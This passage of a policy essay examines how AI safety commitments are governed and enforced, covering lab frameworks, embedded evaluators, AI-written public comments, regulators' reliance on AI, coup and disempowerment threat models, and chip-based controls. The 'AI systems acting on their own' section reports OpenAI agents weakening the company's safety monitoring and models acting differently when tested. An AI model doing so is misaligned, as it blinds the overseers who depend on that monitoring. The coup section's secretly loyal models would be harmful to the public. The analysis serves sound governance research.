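Anthropic's founders and employees may not decide independently. The employees work for the founders, and most own shares that a long pause in development might make less valuable. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to help the founders abandon it.

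| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The nonprofit (it chooses all of them) | The trust |
| Who chooses the overseers | The nonprofit's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Power over a single release | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt it | The trust can only advise, or replace directors |
| Who can end the arrangement | The nonprofit's board, after notice to California | On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
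| Public official with a special duty to watch | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None |

### Amending the safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that says which safeguards a model must have if it has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. All three have rewritten their frameworks, weakening some parts and strengthening others.

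Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. The second version, from October 2024, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic changed the policy so that it had to protect the model from theft by a narrower range of insiders.

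The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

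OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that rules on how people use its products would handle it better. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger. The revision also strengthened the framework by making self-improving AI a separate category and adding research into models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

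In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for models that could speed up AI research. It also said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that society is protected only if they all do. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

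Such clauses are partly justified, because keeping a dangerous model off the market protects few people if a similar one is already freely available. But each company judges for itself when the condition is met, and each has a reason to see its rivals as careless. If three developers have the same clause and one cuts its safeguards, the second may follow, and the third can then cite both, so the developer that cares least about safety sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment makes this slower and more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it.

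Some of the changes were probably corrections. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure many of the dangers the first policies described, and a company that kept every early threshold would have spent effort on tests that proved little. Outsiders struggle to tell a correction from a retreat, because the company has the data and usually publishes the new rule with its own explanation of why the old one was wrong.

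### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, in which AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such acceleration. On 5 November 2026 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with research. METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

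Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the statement, though no public evidence shows that it did.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The aim was to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

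The delay went beyond what Anthropic had told investors to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company's conduct can therefore be stricter than its written commitments. But a company can end a delay it chose, and the effect of this one was probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

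### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

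OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all organisations that study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's November findings about Anthropic are encouraging because an evaluator used internal data to publicly contradict a risk report. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check the strongest evidence for it.

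Because OpenAI uses four organisations, winning over one would not silence the others, but the agreed scopes could still leave parts of the company unexamined. Delays also matter more in AI than in most industries. If an evaluator withheld a warning for 60 days, and the model was due for release in 30, the public would learn of the danger a month after the release.

### What happened to resident bank examiners

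Close supervision of banks seems to work. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings institutions in the American South moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that, after the move, the institutions it supervised took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere.

Working closely with a bank can also change how its supervisors behave. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described an institution that was too deferential to the banks it supervised. It said examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, who weakened findings by pushing for consensus. One employee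 reported seeing capture set in within three weeks.

Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up. The New York Fed later hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and stationed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she lost her job in 2012 after refusing to change that finding. The New York Fed denied that the finding was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. But her secret recordings showed colleagues reluctant to confront the bank, three years after Beim had identified the problem.

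Examiners who work on site can also see too little. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office while dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its reports to its main regulator, and that the regulator had failed to notice the gap or press for the information.

AI evaluators share some of these risks and have others of their own. A bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records, and a bank cannot switch regulators as easily as an AI company can switch evaluators. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict, and its staff may hope to work for the company one day. Evaluators' great advantage over bank examiners is that they can publish their findings. American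 law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, which is partly why the public learned so late of the deference Beim described.

The bank record suggests some precautions. An evaluator could rotate its staff after a year, have colleagues who have never worked inside the company review their conclusions, and let any team member publish a dissent. A fixed-term contract that required a public explanation for early termination would make it harder for a developer to remove an evaluator after an unfavorable report. Six people may be too few to examine all of Anthropic's work, however independent they are.

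### What an outsider can enforce

State AI safety laws have made company policies somewhat more binding. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the framework it publishes, and a developer that breaks its framework can now be fined. The developer may still amend the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

| Commitment | Who outside the company can enforce it | How | Main limit |
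|---|---|---|---|
| The safety framework now in force | California's attorney general | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | The company can rewrite the framework |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Demand information and changes; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | The Office has no protection from the Commission |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control and safety committee | The two attorneys general | Go to court | They must be willing to sue |
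| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Its shareholders | Sue the directors in Delaware | Courts defer to informed, disinterested directors |
| Accuracy of statements to investors | Investors and the US securities regulator | Sue over false or misleading claims | A change of policy isn't a false statement |
| Evaluators' access; voluntary delays | No one in general | Publicity | The company can withdraw them |

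Going public made Anthropic's stated purpose easier to enforce, at least on paper. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported, 2% would be $30 billion, so investors with far smaller stakes can now sue. People harmed by the company's models cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

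A shareholder who sued would find it difficult to win, because they would have to show that the directors hadn't honestly weighed the public interest. Directors who record a discussion of the public interest before each major release can usually rebut that claim. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

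Enforcement also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A developer that could be fined for breaking a promise to "test every model for eight weeks" might instead promise to "test models appropriately". A legislature can counter this by setting minimum requirements for every framework, but it then has to write some of the safety rules itself and keep them up to date.

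## Could AI systems weaken the rules that govern them?

Officials will probably use AI to write detailed AI safety rules and keep them up to date, and people who want weaker rules will probably use it too. Those people can use AI to write public comments, persuade voters and file lawsuits. Researchers have measured all three uses, but hardly ever in disputes over AI rules. Regulators may also come to rely on AI to make judgements. Some already use it, but nobody has shown that this made a regulator more lenient. AI systems could also interfere with oversight without anyone telling them to, though the evidence for this is a small number of incidents and tests.

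### Mass-produced comments

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution in much of Southern California voted seven to five against fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Most agenda items draw a handful of comments. When the agency's security staff wrote to some of the supposed senders, five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

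This evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, according to the campaign's organiser, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates have pressed officials to investigate.

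A similar campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. A business group had paid for the letters, and the oil company Chevron gave that group about $150,000 during the campaign. The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

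Campaigners could flood public consultations with fake comments before they had language models. The US communications regulator received more than 20 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. In more technical proceedings, AI-written comments still seem rare. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that detection software classed 91% of 144 comments from two proceedings at the same agency as entirely human, and only two comments as entirely AI-written.

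The number of comments also matters less to a federal agency than to a local board. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to answer public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A board with elected members is more exposed to mass comments, because 20,000 emails appear to come from 20,000 voters.

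Federal agencies are more likely to respond to a specific argument that they can use. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them to the final texts. Agencies copied wording directly into the rule from about 11% of the comments matched to revised provisions and 26% of those matched to newly added ones. A company, or a small charity that can't afford a regulatory lawyer, might therefore gain more by using AI to write one precise comment than by sending thousands of vague ones.

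Agencies could use AI to manage the volume of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes software that groups comments by the issues they raise and flags near-duplicates from a single source. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would add provisions on verifying electronic submissions, but states that it is not intended to discourage mass comments. Verification would catch invented senders but not real people whom a chatbot had persuaded to write.

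### Persuasion and cheap lawsuits

Chatbots can persuade people in experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In one, some participants talked to a chatbot about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, and others watched a campaign video of up to a minute. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the video by about 14. A conversation holds people's attention for longer than an advert, which may explain some of the difference.

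*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

People don't always act on what they have been persuaded of. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI model would get people to sign real petitions, using 14,779 British adults. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something unpolitical. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that a campaign against an AI rule would find chatbots most useful for getting sympathisers to submit comments. Those comments would be genuine, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with them if the chatbot had told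 the truth. However, the participants were paid, and a campaign would struggle to get strangers to talk to its chatbot for seven minutes.

AI also makes lawsuits easier to start, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay a rule. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people represented themselves in 16.8% of non-prisoner US federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of about 11%. Detection software flagged AI-written text in 18% of the sampled complaints from early 2026 and in almost none from before 2023.

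Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that household debt was growing, and that AI-text detectors are unreliable. A separate study, *The New Pro Se*, excluded complaints written on standard forms and flagged about 14% of the remaining recent complaints as AI-drafted. It found that courts were more likely to dismiss the flagged complaints.

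None of these studies covered legal challenges to regulations, and they are probably weak evidence about such challenges. Shah and Levy found the increase in fairly simple disputes, such as those over consumer credit, but not in specialised fields such as patents. Challenging an AI rule is specialised work, and large AI developers could always afford lawyers. If the law lets members of the public sue to enforce a developer's duties, cheaper lawsuits might even help them more than the developer.

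### When the regulator relies on AI

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The models often come from companies that an AI regulator would oversee. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US agencies for a dollar for the first year. That price makes it easy for agencies to start depending on the models.

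Outsiders can see only part of how governments use AI. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran about 3,000 American and Chinese government documents through a commercial AI-text detector, whose maker partly funded the study. The detector attributed an average of 13% of the text to AI in early 2026 documents from China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's AI rules. It found no AI text in the White House science office's releases or in AI-related documents in the US government's official journal. But the detector looks only for AI-written prose, so it can't reveal whether an official used a model to decide which public comments to read.

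A model can shift an official's judgement without anyone intending it. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared their comments with those people had written. Only 5% of the points made by one model, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's points. The model mostly suggested modifications, and did so on procedural grounds much more often than people did. An official who asked it what was wrong with a draft would hear about wording and deadlines, and might miss that many people didn't want the rule at all.

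The models also tended to agree with some groups more than others. When GPT-4o mini and a human commenter addressed the same issue, the model agreed with government bodies 68% of the time and with labour unions 38%. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, but the gap was smaller. With GPT-5, a stronger model, agreement ranged only from 61% for unions to 68% for industry, and the gap may be smaller still with today's models. The study tested models as commenters, so it doesn't directly measure how they would summarise other people's comments inside an agency.

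The invented AI Licensing Authority shows how a small bias could matter. Suppose it receives 200 applications a year, 20 of them with a serious safety flaw, and staff who read everything catch 80% of the flaws. They stop 16 dangerous training runs and miss four. Now suppose staff are short of time and closely read only the applications a model flags, which include 70% of the flawed ones. They see 14 flawed applications and catch about 11, so about nine get through. The Authority has become more lenient although nobody decided that it should. Staff can notice the change only if they regularly read a random sample of the applications the model did not flag.

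The problem would be worse if an applicant wrote its safety case with the same model the Authority uses to assess it. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models asked to grade texts tended to rate their own writing higher, even when human judges saw no difference in quality.

Regulators usually respond to such worries by keeping AI in an advisory role. Rost describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court did this for a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Judges could consult the score, but they had to receive written warnings about its limits and could not let it determine the sentence. But in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, see a clear risk that the humans who formally make the decision will come to approve the AI's suggestions without checking them.

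Agencies' dependence on AI also gives companies a new argument in court. Former federal officials warn that judges may overturn government actions that relied on AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A developer that disliked a safety rule could challenge the agency's use of AI in writing it.

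Regulators still have good reason to use AI. An agency with 30 engineers can't read everything that several large developers submit, and having a model find 70% of the flaws in an application is much better than leaving it unread.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers think that the same kind of dependence could spread through a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any sudden takeover. The argument runs roughly as follows:

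1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes able to fill most of these roles better or more cheaply.
3. Companies and states that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, so most of them do it.
4. People lose the influence that came from being needed. A strike achieves nothing if AI does the work, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
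5. Each loss makes the others worse. Richer AI companies gain more influence over laws and culture, which then favour further replacement.

If the argument is right, every AI system involved could be doing what its owner wants. A safety regulator that checked each model separately would find nothing wrong, while the public support and tax base that kept it independent shrank.

Critics doubt that people would let AI systems weaken these rules. Citizens could own shares in the AI economy or tax it, and their own AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. Defenders of the claim reply that shares and tax laws protect people only while institutions honour them. Advisers may not help much, since checking that they are trustworthy could be slow and expensive, and people who skip the check can move faster than those who do it.

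Another objection is that the argument is convincing only if something else goes wrong, either AI systems disobeying or a few people seizing power. Defenders answer that an AI system can faithfully serve a company or ministry that does not serve the public. Critics also say that the process isn't new because wealth has always bought influence. That seems true of the early steps, but no past concentration of wealth made most workers and soldiers unnecessary. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the related point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint.

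This is still a forecast built from plausible steps. The third step is the easiest to observe today. The fourth has hardly been tested, because people still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes.

### AI systems acting on their own

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. It said the agents might only have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The report does not show that the agents wanted to escape oversight, and they were not acting against a regulator. But a regulator that relies on a developer's monitoring would lose information whether agents weakened it to hide something or just to finish a task.

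This happened at a company during real work, so it is stronger evidence than a thought experiment. It is still weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, since the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Together with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, it gives regulators a reason to want monitoring that the AI system can't access.

### Needing fewer people to seize power

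In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group take over a state. Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate. In March 1920, for example, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. If AI systems had been running the ministries and processing payments, Kapp might have needed only the ability to instruct them.

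Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty might remain after the army or government adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

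There are good reasons to think a coup that relies on AI is not close. Holding a country still takes physical force, which software alone can't supply. Opponents would also have AI, and a country's armed forces may be slow to give AI control of their weapons. These reasons apply less to smaller abuses, which would need far less automation. A minister who wants to disable an AI regulator today must give improper orders to people, and one of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If models did the inspections, the minister could change their instructions without anyone's agreement.

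### Safeguards and their weaknesses

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and that this be a condition for using agents in important government work. An agent that replaced an official who might have refused an illegal order to delete inspection records would then be designed to refuse it too.

A law-following AI model would need some way to interpret the law, which is often unclear. If it accepts the government's own legal opinions, the government can get a lawyer to approve a questionable order. If it relies on its own reading, officials would be constrained by a machine that nobody elected and that may be wrong. A developer or government that controls the model could also retrain it to obey. And the model would help enforce unjust laws, as officials once enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, unless its designers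 gave it some other reason to refuse. Law-following models seem most useful in blatant cases, such as an order to ignore a court judgment. They would not stop a legislature from lawfully repealing a rule.

An agency can also use models from several suppliers, so that no single company can bias its work or cut it off. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, just as extra vetoes protect a rule only if their holders decide independently. Spangher and colleagues found some evidence that models from different companies share leanings. Four of the five models they tested, three from OpenAI and one from Meta, agreed least with labour unions when given no special instructions. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an AI regulator would also have trouble finding a supplier it doesn't regulate. It could run an openly available model on its own computers, though this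 might be weaker than the models it has to judge.

A regulator that relies on AI models could realistically lose access to them. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a June 2026 report in *Fortune* that Anthropic had disabled two models after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access to them. A foreign regulator that used those models would have needed another way to work. The AI Licensing Authority could prepare by having its staff decide one application in ten without AI, which would also show whether the model was influencing the other nine. This is expensive, and a budget committee may see it as waste. In time the staff might also be worse at the work than the models, and the Authority would then be knowingly giving some applications a poorer review to keep its independence.

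The remaining safeguard is to restrict who may instruct a government's AI systems. A statute could require two officials to approve any change to the instructions given to the Authority's model, and give a court or parliamentary committee access to a log of every change. The approvals would slow the Authority in an emergency, and two officials appointed by the same minister might approve any change. The people who administer the computers may also be able to bypass the procedure, so some researchers want technical locks as well.

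Such a rule also covers only systems that the government admits to using. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Federal auditors have found other agencies' lists incomplete or inaccurate. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California found its agencies using six high-risk automated systems, a year after they had reported none.

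## Can rules be built into hardware or software so that no single party can remove them?

Courts, attorneys general and outside evaluators protect a rule only while they are willing to apply it. Some researchers want to build part of the enforcement into hardware or software. If AI chips stopped after a set amount of computation, for example, a limit on training runs would still hold if the regulator lost its staff or became unwilling to enforce it. Anyone who wanted to lift the limit would have to change the chips or their software, and the designers could require several parties to consent to that change.

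Building in rules that no single party can remove could only work for the most capable models. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, while small models run on hardware that people already own.

### Chips that report where they are

The simplest proposal deals with chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

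To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then impersonate the chip.

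*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that his team had compared timed signals with video inspections, satellite positioning and other methods, and that only timed signals and physical inspections met its standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. He warned, however, that timed signals also have serious limits.

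The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to use some such check. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says the company privately told him it could meet the mandates (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The bill would also accept weaker checks, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

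A chip's location also reveals little about how it is being used. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Chips that limit their own use

Designers of remote off-switches propose licences that expire, so that a chip slows down or stops unless it receives a new licence with a valid signature. A "stop" message would be unreliable because the chip's owner could block it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that a software update could add a licence system to some existing chips within a year, though an attacker with expensive equipment might get round it.

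A licence could also cover a fixed amount of computation. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance and disables a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

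*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal to seal each chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip. The second processor could block training runs above a limit, halt training until a model passed a test, or keep a model encrypted so that it ran only on approved chips. But it couldn't distinguish someone searching for software security flaws to repair them from someone searching for flaws to exploit.

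No one has yet built an enclosure like this that could withstand a government with time and physical access. Ansari argues that the right standard is to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, because preventing it is unrealistic. Even detection requires equipment that is hard to get. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the tamper-proof cameras nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially.

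*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead of modifying its chips. A device would take a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data centre. The operator would keep the data, and an inspector could later ask for any part of it and check that it matched its fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would give a 96% chance of finding a misreported one. The device wouldn't prevent a secret training run, but it would make the results hard to get out, provided inspectors could rule out hidden cables and transmitters.

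| Mechanism | What it could enforce | Who would hold the keys | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location signals | Limits on where chips go | Each chip holds its own; a government or company runs the servers | Near-term |
| Metering and expiring licences | A cap on computation | A regulator, or several parties jointly | Needs research |
| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | Detailed rules on training, testing and use | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Needs research |
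| Joint approval of training runs | No large run without the approvers' consent | Each approver holds one | Speculative; no prototype |
| Fingerprints of data-centre traffic | Honest reporting of what the chips did | Neither side has to trust the other's processors | A design, not yet a device |

The first four ratings are Ansari's. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that prototypes of location checks already work on the H100. Metering is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it, or five and a half to eight years in all. Nvidia is laying some of the groundwork for commercial reasons, but not yet at the scale of the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips. Older Nvidia chips could prove what they were running only one at a time, and VentureBeat reports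 that a system Nvidia announced in 2026 extends this kind of protection across 72 chips.

### Dividing control of the keys

If the rules on a chip can change, someone must be able to sign the changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests giving keys to several approvers, probably major states, and works through how they might share control:

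1. Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
2. Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, so that owners can't keep an old version by ignoring updates.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one. Otherwise a single approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

The third step has a loophole, because some approvers could publicly sign a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Requiring a majority of approvers to agree to extensions makes this harder, and so does having chips report which version they run.

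The same arrangement could work within one country. The hypothetical AI Licensing Authority could give each of five people a key, and chips would accept new rules only if enough of the five signed them.

| Signatures required | Keyholders who can force a change | Keyholders who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 of 5 | Any 4 | Any 2 |
| 5 of 5 | All 5 | Any 1 |

Requiring more signatures to change the rules makes capture harder but obstruction easier. If all five keyholders had to sign, one could freeze the rules permanently by carelessly losing a key. As with vetoes, extra keys add little protection if their holders all answer to the same minister.

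### Governable AI and its assumptions

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect rules from the AI system itself. A simple, separate program would sit between the AI system and whatever it controls, such as a car. The program would check every command against a set of rules and replace forbidden commands with safe ones. It would load only rules with a valid digital signature, and could require signatures from several people.

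Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that even an infinitely intelligent AI could not break this arrangement. It depends on three stated assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks, never by physically tampering with hardware.
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the system from threatening society.

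The proof also assumes that the signing keys stay secret and that the cryptography has no undiscovered weakness.

The proof depends most on its third assumption, that good rules exist. Given such rules, it shows that the AI can't alter or evade them. The assumption is reasonable for a car, where a rule can cap the steering angle at a given speed. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot, because nobody knows how to write an exact rule that separates dangerous advice on biology from a useful lesson.

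In these modest experiments, a small language model planned routes across simple grids, succeeding on 90% of the smallest maps and 10% of the largest. When a program rejected each illegal move and made the model try again, the model succeeded every time.

The second assumption limits how useful Governable AI is to a regime, because it treats the AI as the attacker and the machine's owner as honest. The chip proposals, by contrast, treat the owner as a possible attacker. Governable AI also gives no protection against the people who sign the rules.

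### The DAO and Beanstalk

Some organisations have already tried operating under rules enforced by code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can alter it. One was The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Its terms stated that the code prevailed over any descriptions of the code.

That June, someone exploited a flaw in the code to withdraw about $50 million. The code allowed the withdrawal, but it also held the money for several weeks before anyone could spend it. The Ethereum community spent that time arguing about what to do. In July, most of the people running the network adopted new software that rewrote the ledger and let investors reclaim their money. A minority thought this betrayed Ethereum's purpose and kept using the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

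The ledger was therefore permanent only while its operators were willing to keep running the same software, much as Hart thought a law lasts while officials accept it. The community also did not treat everyone alike. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, which froze more than $150 million. The owners asked for a rescue but never got one. The DAO had held about 14% of all the currency on Ethereum, which gave far more people a stake in saving it.

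Beanstalk, a digital currency project, let its holders vote on changes to its code. Ordinary changes took about a week, but an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put one into effect after a day. In April 2022 someone borrowed enough money to hold that majority for a few seconds and, following the voting rules at every step, passed a proposal that emptied the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

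The Beanstalk proposal had been public for a day, but nobody stopped it. A delay protects a regime only if someone is watching and has the power to intervene. Beanstalk could also have counted only votes from people who had held their stake for some time. Regulators face a similar problem when a minister fills three vacant seats on a commission just before an important vote.

The emergency procedure did the most damage because it let a majority do anything a normal vote could do, but faster. An emergency power that could only pause the system would have been much less useful to a thief. When Beanstalk restarted that August, votes no longer changed the code automatically, and a small group of keyholders had to carry them out. This made the project safer from sudden majorities but more dependent on those few people.

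### A new point of capture

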